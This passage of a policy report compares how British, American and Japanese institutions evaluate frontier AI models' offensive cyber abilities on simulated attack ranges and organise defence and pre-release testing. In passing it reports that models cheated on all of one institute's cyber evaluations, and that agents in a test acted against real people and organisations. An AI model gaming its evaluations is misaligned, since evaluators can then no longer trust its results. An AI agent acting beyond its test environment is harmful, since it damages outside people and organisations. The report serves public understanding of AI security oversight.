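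UK AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Mythos Preview failed by getting stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the result was weak evidence of its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

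Two things make all these scores harder to interpret. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker with more money to spend might get more out of it. The institute also reported on its blog in July that testers had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A pass may therefore mean that the model found a way around the task, and testers have to read the record of the attempt to find out.

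### What doubles every few months

A model's cyber time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, usually 80%, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. To get these task times, UK AISI timed experts on over a third of the short tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, though the model itself may take much more or less time than that.

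In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. In a year, the horizon would grow to about 2.8 times its length at the slower rate and 5.9 times at the faster one, so a horizon of 16 minutes would reach about 45 or 94 minutes.

The ministers apparently rounded 4.7 months down to "every 4 months", which means growth of eight times a year. Over two years, the time horizon would grow 64 times instead of about 34. They also wrote that the models' "capabilities" were doubling, which is broader than what the institute had measured, since a model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

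The institute recalculated its estimate leaving out each model in turn. The doubling times ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, so the trend before Mythos Preview didn't depend on any single model. Data on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. This supports the institute's estimate because METR made its own tasks and measurements.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, but the institute had no tasks hard enough to tell by how much. The longest task in the set would take a person 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though the institute limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon.

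### A range with better defences

The Last Ones range has no defenders. In a real company, a security team might notice an account scanning every machine, cut it off and change the passwords. On the range, a model can set off alarms without consequence. The network also lacks defensive software, and its builders included a route for the attacker. In April, UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them.

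The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results for the hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately built route in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

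Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for its corporate, management and research work. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The model had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give it control of the research systems. It received no instructions on how to do this. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

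GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may refer to the model's fastest run. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time the institute used it.

Zero Energy was still easier to break into than a well-run company would be. Its machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to alarms. The testers had switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work well on the simulated machines, and the range had no software updates from September 2026 or later. A mistake in the router's settings also let a model reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. But a bigger budget or a human helper could have improved the models' results, and UK AISI regards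 its findings as a lower limit on what the models can do.

Alongside the test, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a response by Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as warning that the result didn't prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. He also said that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. He advised organisations to disconnect services that don't need the internet, fix flaws within hours rather than days, and take offline any old system they can't scan, update or monitor properly.

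Haigh acknowledged, as the ministers had in April, that none of this advice was new. The tests made it more urgent. An organisation that takes a week to install updates would have to reorganise its work to install them in hours, and probably accept that some updates will break things.

### Forecasts and measurements

The NCSC also publishes its own threat assessments, in which it forecasts what attackers will do using classified intelligence, published research and industry knowledge. Like incident records, these assessments can differ from UK AISI's test results without either being wrong.

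In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" to develop by 2027, and that skilled people would still need to take part. On the government scale the agency uses, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35%. The report also warned that technical surprise was likely.

The Last Ones didn't contradict this judgement, since an attack on an undefended network is hardly advanced. Zero Energy comes closer to contradicting it, because the models found a way through a hardened network without human help. A forecaster who knew this would probably give a higher figure than 25 to 35%. But an advanced attack on a real target also has to get past people who respond, and UK AISI has not yet tested models on a range with human defenders.

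The AI Security Institute's measurements support the NCSC's forecast that these abilities would spread as capable open models made it easier to build hacking tools. In July 2026 the institute reported that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Its earlier measurements, for models released between January and September 2025, had put the gap at six to ten months. If that pattern holds, an ability that only a few approved customers can use in April may be available to anyone before the end of the year.

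The NCSC's tone had changed by 2026. According to Futurescot, the agency warned that frontier AI could shift the balance in favour of attackers. It also set out a plan for defensive agents, some to search systems for weaknesses and others to detect and contain intrusions in real time.

Sceptics thought the alarm over Mythos Preview went too far. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* gives one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to the idea that a single model would quickly bring down the internet, but a weaker one to the tests, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool and the public version of a model has safeguards.

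Later events weakened the sceptics' case but didn't settle the matter. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. By December, The Jakarta Post had reported recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Neither report shows that the attackers would have failed without AI.

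### People and projects in common

The NCSC helps design and review ranges because it knows what a well-defended network looks like, and this work is the clearest link between the two bodies. It has also helped with the institute's own security. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the NCSC supported the changes that let most testing resume after agents in one of the institute's tests had acted against real people and organisations.

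The institute has also had a director from GCHQ, Adam Beaumont, though by September 2026 Henry de Zoete held the post. Appointing someone from GCHQ probably makes it easier to share sensitive information, but this is a weaker link than a formal arrangement because it ends when the person leaves.

The government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with initial funding of £8.2 million. The laboratory brings GCHQ and the NCSC together with universities and companies to study how AI affects national security. Its connection with UK AISI is less visible than the others. In the institute's list of blog posts up to late October 2026, the NCSC appears as a partner on several subjects, but the laboratory doesn't appear. The two may still work together, since bodies connected with GCHQ often keep their work private.

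### Searching the government's own code

UK AISI and the NCSC have also helped to use frontier models for defence. The UK government's case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes hackathons in mid-2026 at which government teams looked for flaws in their own software. It starts from the concern that a high score on tests like UK AISI's may not translate into finding and fixing real flaws.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, led the project. Teams met in person every week and used the models to search code that the government had already published. Specialists from UK AISI and the NCSC worked closely with them. The case study doesn't give a more detailed breakdown of who did what, but the departments' teams built their own tools and decided which flaws to fix first. UK AISI and the NCSC were therefore both advisers, and the NCSC was also a partner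 in the body that ran the project.

One team passed each set of code through six AI agents in turn, and each agent challenged the previous one's conclusions. A person then checked every line of the result. Another team ran ordinary scanning software, then had a model investigate the findings, including whether an attacker could combine several small flaws into a serious one.

The most striking flaw they found was in an important government digital service. When somebody commented on a proposed change to the service's code, an automated process copied text from the comment into a command and ran it. An outsider could therefore put their own command in a comment, and might have been able to steal the secret keys that the process used and alter the service's code.

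In a month the teams spent £13,000 on tokens and produced 407 findings across nine organisations. That is about £32 per finding, excluding the salaries of everyone who checked and fixed them. The organisations already knew about some of the findings and had other protections in place. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

The main difficulty was that agents reported possible flaws much faster than people could confirm them, so a careless search moved the work to an already busy security team. The teams also concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how they used it. This agreed with research by UK AISI, which had found that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well when the task is well designed.

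UK AISI tried something similar on its own research platform. UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in the platform's settings.

By October the government had reported a larger total. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) states that two pilots had helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports only that the pilots had identified them and that work continued on patching them faster. The difference matters because an attacker with a similar model could still exploit a flaw that the government has found but not fixed. The government planned to extend the programme, and the coordination centre's next phase was to include code that departments keep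 private.

### Access that depends on Washington

The UK has no major frontier developer, so both the tests and the defensive work depend largely on American models. The government tried to build closer relations with the companies that make them. At the NCSC's CYBERUK conference in April, Jarvis asked leading AI companies to help build national cyber defences, according to the UK government's *Call to action for AI companies*. By September, the more immediate question was whether the institute could still test the companies' new models.

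Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving UK AISI access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. OpenAI, however, had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

The loss of access seemed to spread later that month. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to ITPro's summary of a Politico report, the request to withhold new models from British testers came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this had been policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The Indian Express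 notes, however, that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

Such a gap would harm the tests more than it would harm the search for flaws in government code. If the coordination centre's teams are right, a slightly older model can find many of the same flaws. But testing it wouldn't show what the newest model can do, which is the information ministers used in April.

On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, and he credited conversations between ministers and technology executives around a recent summit with King Charles. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". UK AISI still had no legal right to the models. It needed OpenAI's cooperation to run the Zero Energy tests as it did, with the cyber safeguards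 on OpenAI's models disabled. By 1 December the institute had published no Zero Energy results for other developers' models, though it expected to test some.

Open models are easier to test because their developers can't easily withhold them once the weights are public. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, a few days before anyone could download the model.

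The institutes found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. A model earns points for each stage it completes between a known flaw and a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model until then. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

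This was reassuring about the model's ability but less so about its safeguards, which didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal would therefore get much the same help as the testers did. The institutes called their findings preliminary because the way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited the tests they could run. The assessment also shows that British and American testers were working closely together about two months before the White House reportedly asked for models to be kept from the British.

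The October budget gave UK AISI an additional £120 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists a separate £70 million for a centre at the NCSC that will track the country's exposure to software flaws, and £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" of defensive agents. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), Narayan argued that the UK shouldn't rely entirely on overseas technology, and the budget also included £140 million more to back British AI companies.

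That will take years to affect access to frontier models, if it ever does. In the short term, according to a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, many organisations will largely use the frontier companies' tools to find flaws. The £120 million can pay for more testers and harder ranges, but American companies and the White House will still decide which American models the institute can test.

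## The United States: from a taskforce led by the institute to tests led by the NSA

The United States started with an arrangement similar to the British one. From November 2024, its AI institute chaired a taskforce through which the NSA, CISA and other agencies could join the institute's tests. In June 2026, an executive order put the NSA director in charge of deciding which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify for a government review before release. The order does not mention the institute by name.

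### A taskforce around the institute

The institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members. The Defense Department joined through the NSA and its digital and AI office, and the Department of Homeland Security through CISA and other agencies. The Energy Department joined with ten national laboratories, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024), and the National Institutes of Health also took part. By May 2026, the taskforce had more than ten participating agencies.

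NIST says only that the members contribute expertise, technical infrastructure and resources. The NSA and CISA can presumably offer knowledge of real attackers and networks, as the NCSC does for UK AISI. The members also develop new tests and assess risks together, and run red-teaming exercises.

The institute obtained the models through its agreements with companies. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and the institute has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS.

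The agreements also support testing in classified environments. There, an NSA specialist could test whether a model can reproduce a foreign intelligence service's technique, without revealing that the United States knows about it. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. It gave no breakdown by subject, so outsiders can't tell how many concerned hacking or how many were classified.

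In the same announcement, CAISI described itself as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI systems, a role Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given it. Four weeks later, President Trump signed an order that gave part of that role to other agencies.

### The order, clause by clause

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, was a response to new models, particularly Claude Mythos Preview, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). In the full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Section 2 covers the defence of computer systems and Section 3 covers the testing of models. Section 4 directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

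Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to build the testing scheme: the treasury secretary, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary) acting through the NSA director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the CISA director. They had to consult the White House chief of staff through the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, and the commerce secretary through the director of NIST. CAISI had no role of its own. It could therefore advise only through NIST or take part under a phrase that allows coordination with other agencies "as appropriate".

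Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmarking process to assess AI models' cyber abilities and for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science assistant, the CISA director and, where appropriate, others in the War Department. NIST is no longer among those consulted at this step.

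The order's wording doesn't make fully clear whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides whether a particular model has passed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the director does both. That seems right, because the order gives no other official the job of judging individual models. The order also has no public definition of a covered frontier model. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers, but a developer can't check its own model against a published threshold.

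Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then help select the "trusted partners" who will get the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure. The access comes with requirements on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

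The 30 days are a maximum and are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which would normally come before the public release. Many press accounts describe this as access for 30 days before release. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and that he understood the 30 to be calendar days. He called the change a "game changer" because companies could fit the review in with their other preparations and release on time.

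Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different account, telling senators that the only change to the draft was a shorter deadline for setting up the order's clearinghouse, also from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). He and Sacks may have had different drafts in mind. Senator Mark Warner, who had seen a draft, called the final order "watered-down" and said the earlier text went beyond voluntary cooperation on cyber security.

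Clause (c) bars anyone from using Section 3 to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models, so a developer can formally refuse to take part. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, doubts that companies felt free to refuse. While officials were working on the framework, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. De Mooy thinks companies probably calculated that resisting would harm them more than complying.

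### Heron under the order

Heron, the invented model from the earlier example, shows how the timing might work. Its developer plans to release it in six weeks. The unpublished framework may add steps that aren't in the order.

The developer first asks whether Heron is covered. The order sets no deadline for an answer, so suppose the classified tests and the consultations take a week. The NSA director then decides that Heron is above the threshold. The developer learns the decision but may not learn how far above the threshold Heron was, or which ability put it there.

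The developer next gives the government access to Heron. If the government uses the full 30 days, 37 of the 42 days will have passed before any trusted partner sees the model. A bank chosen as a partner would have five days to search its systems with Heron and repair what it found before everyone else got access. Even if it worked as fast as Narayan claims the UK government does, its repairs would take eight days.

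The developer could avoid the time pressure by approaching the government earlier, since the order covers models under development. Sacks's argument that the review need not delay a release depends on this. But a model may still be improving in its last months of training, so an early decision could be about a weaker model than the one the public gets.

If Heron falls below the threshold, the order's early access provision doesn't apply, but the institute could still test Heron under its own agreement with the developer.

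During the tests, Heron might also find the unknown flaw in the file-transfer program. Section 3 contains no instruction on what the NSA should do with such a flaw. The agency helps protect American networks, but as a signals intelligence agency it also has an interest in flaws it could use against foreign ones. The obvious place to report the flaw would be the clearinghouse that the order creates in Section 2.

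### Gold Eagle

The order gave the treasury secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that chose to join. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they were real, and help decide which to fix first. The secretary had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The White House (2026) announced on 14 July that the clearinghouse had launched under the name Gold Eagle and had already begun to receive reports.

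Suppose 40 banks use the same open-source software, and each uses an AI model to look for flaws in it in the same week. The volunteer who maintains the software gets 40 reports, many about the same flaw and some about no flaw at all. A clearinghouse could confirm the flaw once, send the volunteer a single report, and tell the banks what to do until a patch was ready. A White House official quoted in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) said the purpose was to avoid this sort of waste. Engineers from industry and government would then work on the fixes together.

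Early accounts differ on who runs Gold Eagle. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes the Treasury as its manager and CISA and the Defense Department as contributors. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not specified who would oversee daily operations, how it would protect sensitive data, or how Gold Eagle would fit with CISA's existing programmes.

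The order required only that the Treasury consult CISA, but CISA has since taken a much larger and more visible role. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched software to screen and organise these reports, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University had worked with the White House on the platform that receives the reports.

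The Treasury is an unusual choice to lead work on software flaws. It may have been chosen because Bessent was in touch with the AI companies and had brought their executives together with the heads of the largest banks. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* predicted that the clearinghouse would concentrate on finance at first. But large banks already have strong security teams and would probably cope better without help than a small water company would.

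The order leaves those smaller organisations mainly to CISA. Within 30 days CISA had to issue binding directives and other guidance to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. It also had to improve access to security tools for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, the tools could include covered frontier models.

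Gold Eagle can't require companies to report or fix flaws. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* argues that Gold Eagle's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. A company that reports an unpatched flaw in its own product could be badly hurt if the information leaked. When Gold Eagle launched, the main legal protections for such sharing, under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, were due to expire on 30 September 2026.

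Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had oversold Gold Eagle, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Checking reports was also the bottleneck in the British hackathons, so even a service that only sorted reports well would remove much of the work.

### The framework since August

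The White House finished the framework for testing models by its deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start to use it. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House did say it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. People familiar with the matter told Politico that the vetting would apply only to American developers' top models.

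In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process had been "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. His remark is the best public evidence that the reviews are happening, but it comes from the company under review. Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish results or confirm that a review took place.

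*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 August that the NSA's deputy director wanted access to every model but did not name the companies taking part. This sounds much broader than the order, which offers early access only to covered models. But the NSA can't tell whether a model is above the threshold without testing it or relying on someone else's tests, so it can't easily avoid getting access to some models that turn out to be harmless.

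The secrecy soon led to a lawsuit against federal agencies. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the suit on 3 September, along with allegations that the framework could hide corruption and manipulation of AI. No public evidence supports those allegations, but they are difficult to disprove while the process is unpublished. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

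### Two routes into the government

A company with a new model now has two possible routes into the US government.

| | Institute's agreements and TRAINS | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The institute, as chair of TRAINS | The NSA director decides which models are covered |
| Subjects | Cyber security, chemistry, biology, nuclear security and others | Cyber abilities only |
| Models | Those of companies with agreements, before or after release | Models above a classified threshold |
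| CISA's part | Member of TRAINS | Helps build the benchmark; the NSA director consults it |
| NSA's part | Member of TRAINS | Helps build the benchmark and makes the determination |
| Can a company refuse? | Yes | Yes |

The routes overlap when a company wants a model's hacking ability tested before release. CAISI was supposed to be the main contact for these tests, but it can't tell the company whether the model is covered.

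How much the overlap matters depends on what the institute does inside the framework. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* relayed a report that the institute would play a "crucial" role. In October, a Reuters report carried by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, described it as having a role. If the institute runs some of the tests on the NSA's behalf, or manages contact with the companies, a developer would hardly notice the overlap. If the institute and the NSA work separately, the developer may have to prepare special versions of its model twice and could get different answers about how dangerous the model is.

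The institute keeps the subjects that the order leaves out. For example, a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model under the order. The institute also keeps its work on foreign models, such as its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British.

### An institute without a permanent director

The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the institute's director in April 2026. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also the institute's acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

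The institute had little say in the year's biggest decisions. When the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Fall had reportedly been briefed on what Mythos could do, and his office seems to have tested the model a few days earlier. Transformer concludes that these tests barely affected the outcome, which senior White House and cabinet figures fought over. The institute also played a minor role in the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6.

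Congress appropriates $10 million a year for the institute. Transformer puts its total budget for 2026 at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. This explains why the Associated Press puts the British institute's budget at eight times the American one's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of $80 million to $90 million.

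The bill that a House committee advanced in June would raise the institute's funding to $20 million and commission a study on moving it out of NIST. Lawmakers wanted to authorise more, but a procedural rule stopped them. The draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, included $100 million for the institute.

Also in June, the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The Kimi K3 assessment still came out on 23 July. On 24 November the institute released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. The Associated Press was therefore not quite right when it wrote on 8 November that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

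Uplift is the help a model gives people beyond what they could already manage. One way to measure it is to give the same task to two similar groups, one with the model and one without. If 30% succeed without the model and 45% succeed with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A government can learn more about misuse from this than from a score for the model alone, because beginners may not know how to use a correct answer.

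The institute's benchmark with Scale AI is also relevant to uplift. Scale ran about 30 models on its chemistry questions and found that they were generally right about half the time, FedScoop reported in October. The models often answered even after recognising that a question could have a harmful use. Results like these are useful, but neither they nor a document on methods can replace an assessment of a particular new model. British companies could read UK AISI's findings on Mythos Preview in April, but American companies have had no comparable assessment of a new American model from their own government since June.

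Transformer offers some further evidence that the institute has fallen behind. OpenAI's release documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none. The Americans may have found less, or they may have reported their findings privately, particularly if the tests were classified.

The institute has moved closer to the White House. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three of the institute's senior officials there, according to CNA. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The informal reporting arrangement that the Associated Press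 described in November looks like the same plan, or part of it.

Supporters of the change hope it will bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos episode suggests that they have a point, since an institute that tests a model, only for others to decide without its results, would benefit from being more closely involved in the decision. Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. I think this risk is greatest when a test result is awkward for a decision that Cairncross or Kratsios has already made. Because the assessments are unpublished, outsiders would not know if this happened.

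### The case for the NSA

There are good reasons to involve the NSA. To judge whether Heron can do anything new, a tester has to know what the best attackers can already do, and some of that knowledge is secret. The NSA also has the buildings, networks and cleared staff for classified work. Even some critics accept the principle. De Mooy points out that governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades.

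Secret tests have an advantage because developers can't train their models to pass them. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, doing well on them without having the general ability they are meant to measure. Semafor's columnist adds that early knowledge of a model's abilities could help the government in both attack and defence, and that the government would want to keep it private anyway. He also suspects that the framework contains little worth hiding, because the science of testing is so immature. If he is right, that is also a reason to let more outsiders check the framework for mistakes.

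These arguments are a stronger case for the NSA taking part than for it making the final decision. The agency was already a member of TRAINS, and the institute's agreements already allowed classified tests. But a small institute without a permanent director might struggle to weigh secret intelligence against a company's release plans.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while the government keeps the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since a utility currently cannot find out whether it qualifies.

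These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, and they already have secure facilities. But they would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which contains the NSA, would choose them and already has contracts with them. One of the proposed assessors, the Software Engineering Institute, also helped build Gold Eagle's reporting platform. The centres could still catch technical errors, but disagreeing with the NSA over policy would be awkward for them.

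De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold and keeping the tests secret. Export controls have long combined public limits, on things like the length of encryption keys, with classified methods of assessment. Hacking ability is harder to express as a number than key length. A cyber time horizon might work, but UK AISI ran out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. De Mooy also suggests a public limit based on computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know when to approach the government.

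Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background. The order's benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so it could not help with those subjects even if the NSA published it.

### CISA and the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, civil society groups and operators of critical infrastructure. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also a member. The next day, Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the announcement did not mention CISA.

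A month later CISA was still absent from public discussion of the group. Experts said in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency routinely deals with these companies, but an intelligence chief has much less reason to know who runs security at a regional water company.

CISA had also worked with industry to prepare for AI incidents. After the four-hour simulated attack in 2024, it held a second exercise, and in January 2025 it published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The playbook explains what companies can voluntarily share about AI-related incidents and flaws, and how CISA will handle that information. A new task force would need time to build similar working relationships.

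CISA still has its duties under the June order, and in October it published guidance with the NSA and CAISSI on test environments, so its absence from public discussion doesn't prove that the White House has excluded it. But the order doesn't clearly give CISA the right to share findings from the classified tests. For example, if the NSA found that Heron could break into water companies' control systems, CISA would know whom to warn but might need the NSA's permission before explaining why.

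## Japan: an AI institute inside a public body with cyber security duties

Japan's AI institute, J-AISI, has its secretariat in the IPA, a body that already worked on cyber security. People who study attacks on AI models therefore work alongside people who receive reports of ordinary software flaws. The National Cybersecurity Office, rather than J-AISI or the IPA, runs the national response to cyber attacks. When Claude Mythos Preview alarmed the government in 2026, that office led the response and J-AISI had a supporting role.

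### What the IPA does

The IPA receives private reports of flaws in software and websites. If the flaw is in a software product, a separate response centre, JPCERT/CC, contacts the maker and arranges a date for publication. An IPA team called J-CRAT also advises victims of targeted attacks, in which an intruder picks out one organisation and may stay hidden in its network for months.

The IPA's other work is mostly preventive. It certifies IT products that independent laboratories have tested against international criteria, and publishes an annual ranking of the ten main security threats. It wrote guidelines with the economy ministry for company boards on managing cyber risk. It also trains security staff from infrastructure companies. In July 2026, one class produced the IPA's *生成 AI および AI エージェントを安全に活用するための手引書* (2026), a handbook on using generative AI and AI agents safely.

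J-AISI therefore started with a host that companies already knew. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) puts its staff at about 30, including part-timers, compared with about 60 at the US institute and 200 at UK AISI. Some J-AISI staff also have posts at the IPA. Kazuaki Nimura, for example, is J-AISI's chief researcher and also works in the IPA's digital engineering department. J-AISI's executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurance company Sompo Holdings.

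### Who decides, who advises and who handles attacks

The IPA houses J-AISI but doesn't set its direction alone. A council run by the Cabinet Office's science and technology secretariat considers government policy on AI safety, and J-AISI reports its plans and results to it. The council consists of 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations, which are the IPA and four research institutes (AIST, NICT, RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics).

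A steering committee chaired by Murakami deals with J-AISI's own projects. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), the committee's members come from the partner organisations and from the ministries, which send officials at section-chief level. Ministries can also second staff to J-AISI or give an official an additional post there.

| Body | Part in J-AISI | Part in handling attacks on infrastructure |
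|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | Runs the council that considers policy | Issues warnings on economic security |
| J-AISI's executive director | Chairs the committee that plans projects | None in the reporting chain |
| National Cybersecurity Office | Member of the council | Collects incident reports and sends out warnings |
| National Police Agency | Member of the council | Advises victims and may act on the ground |
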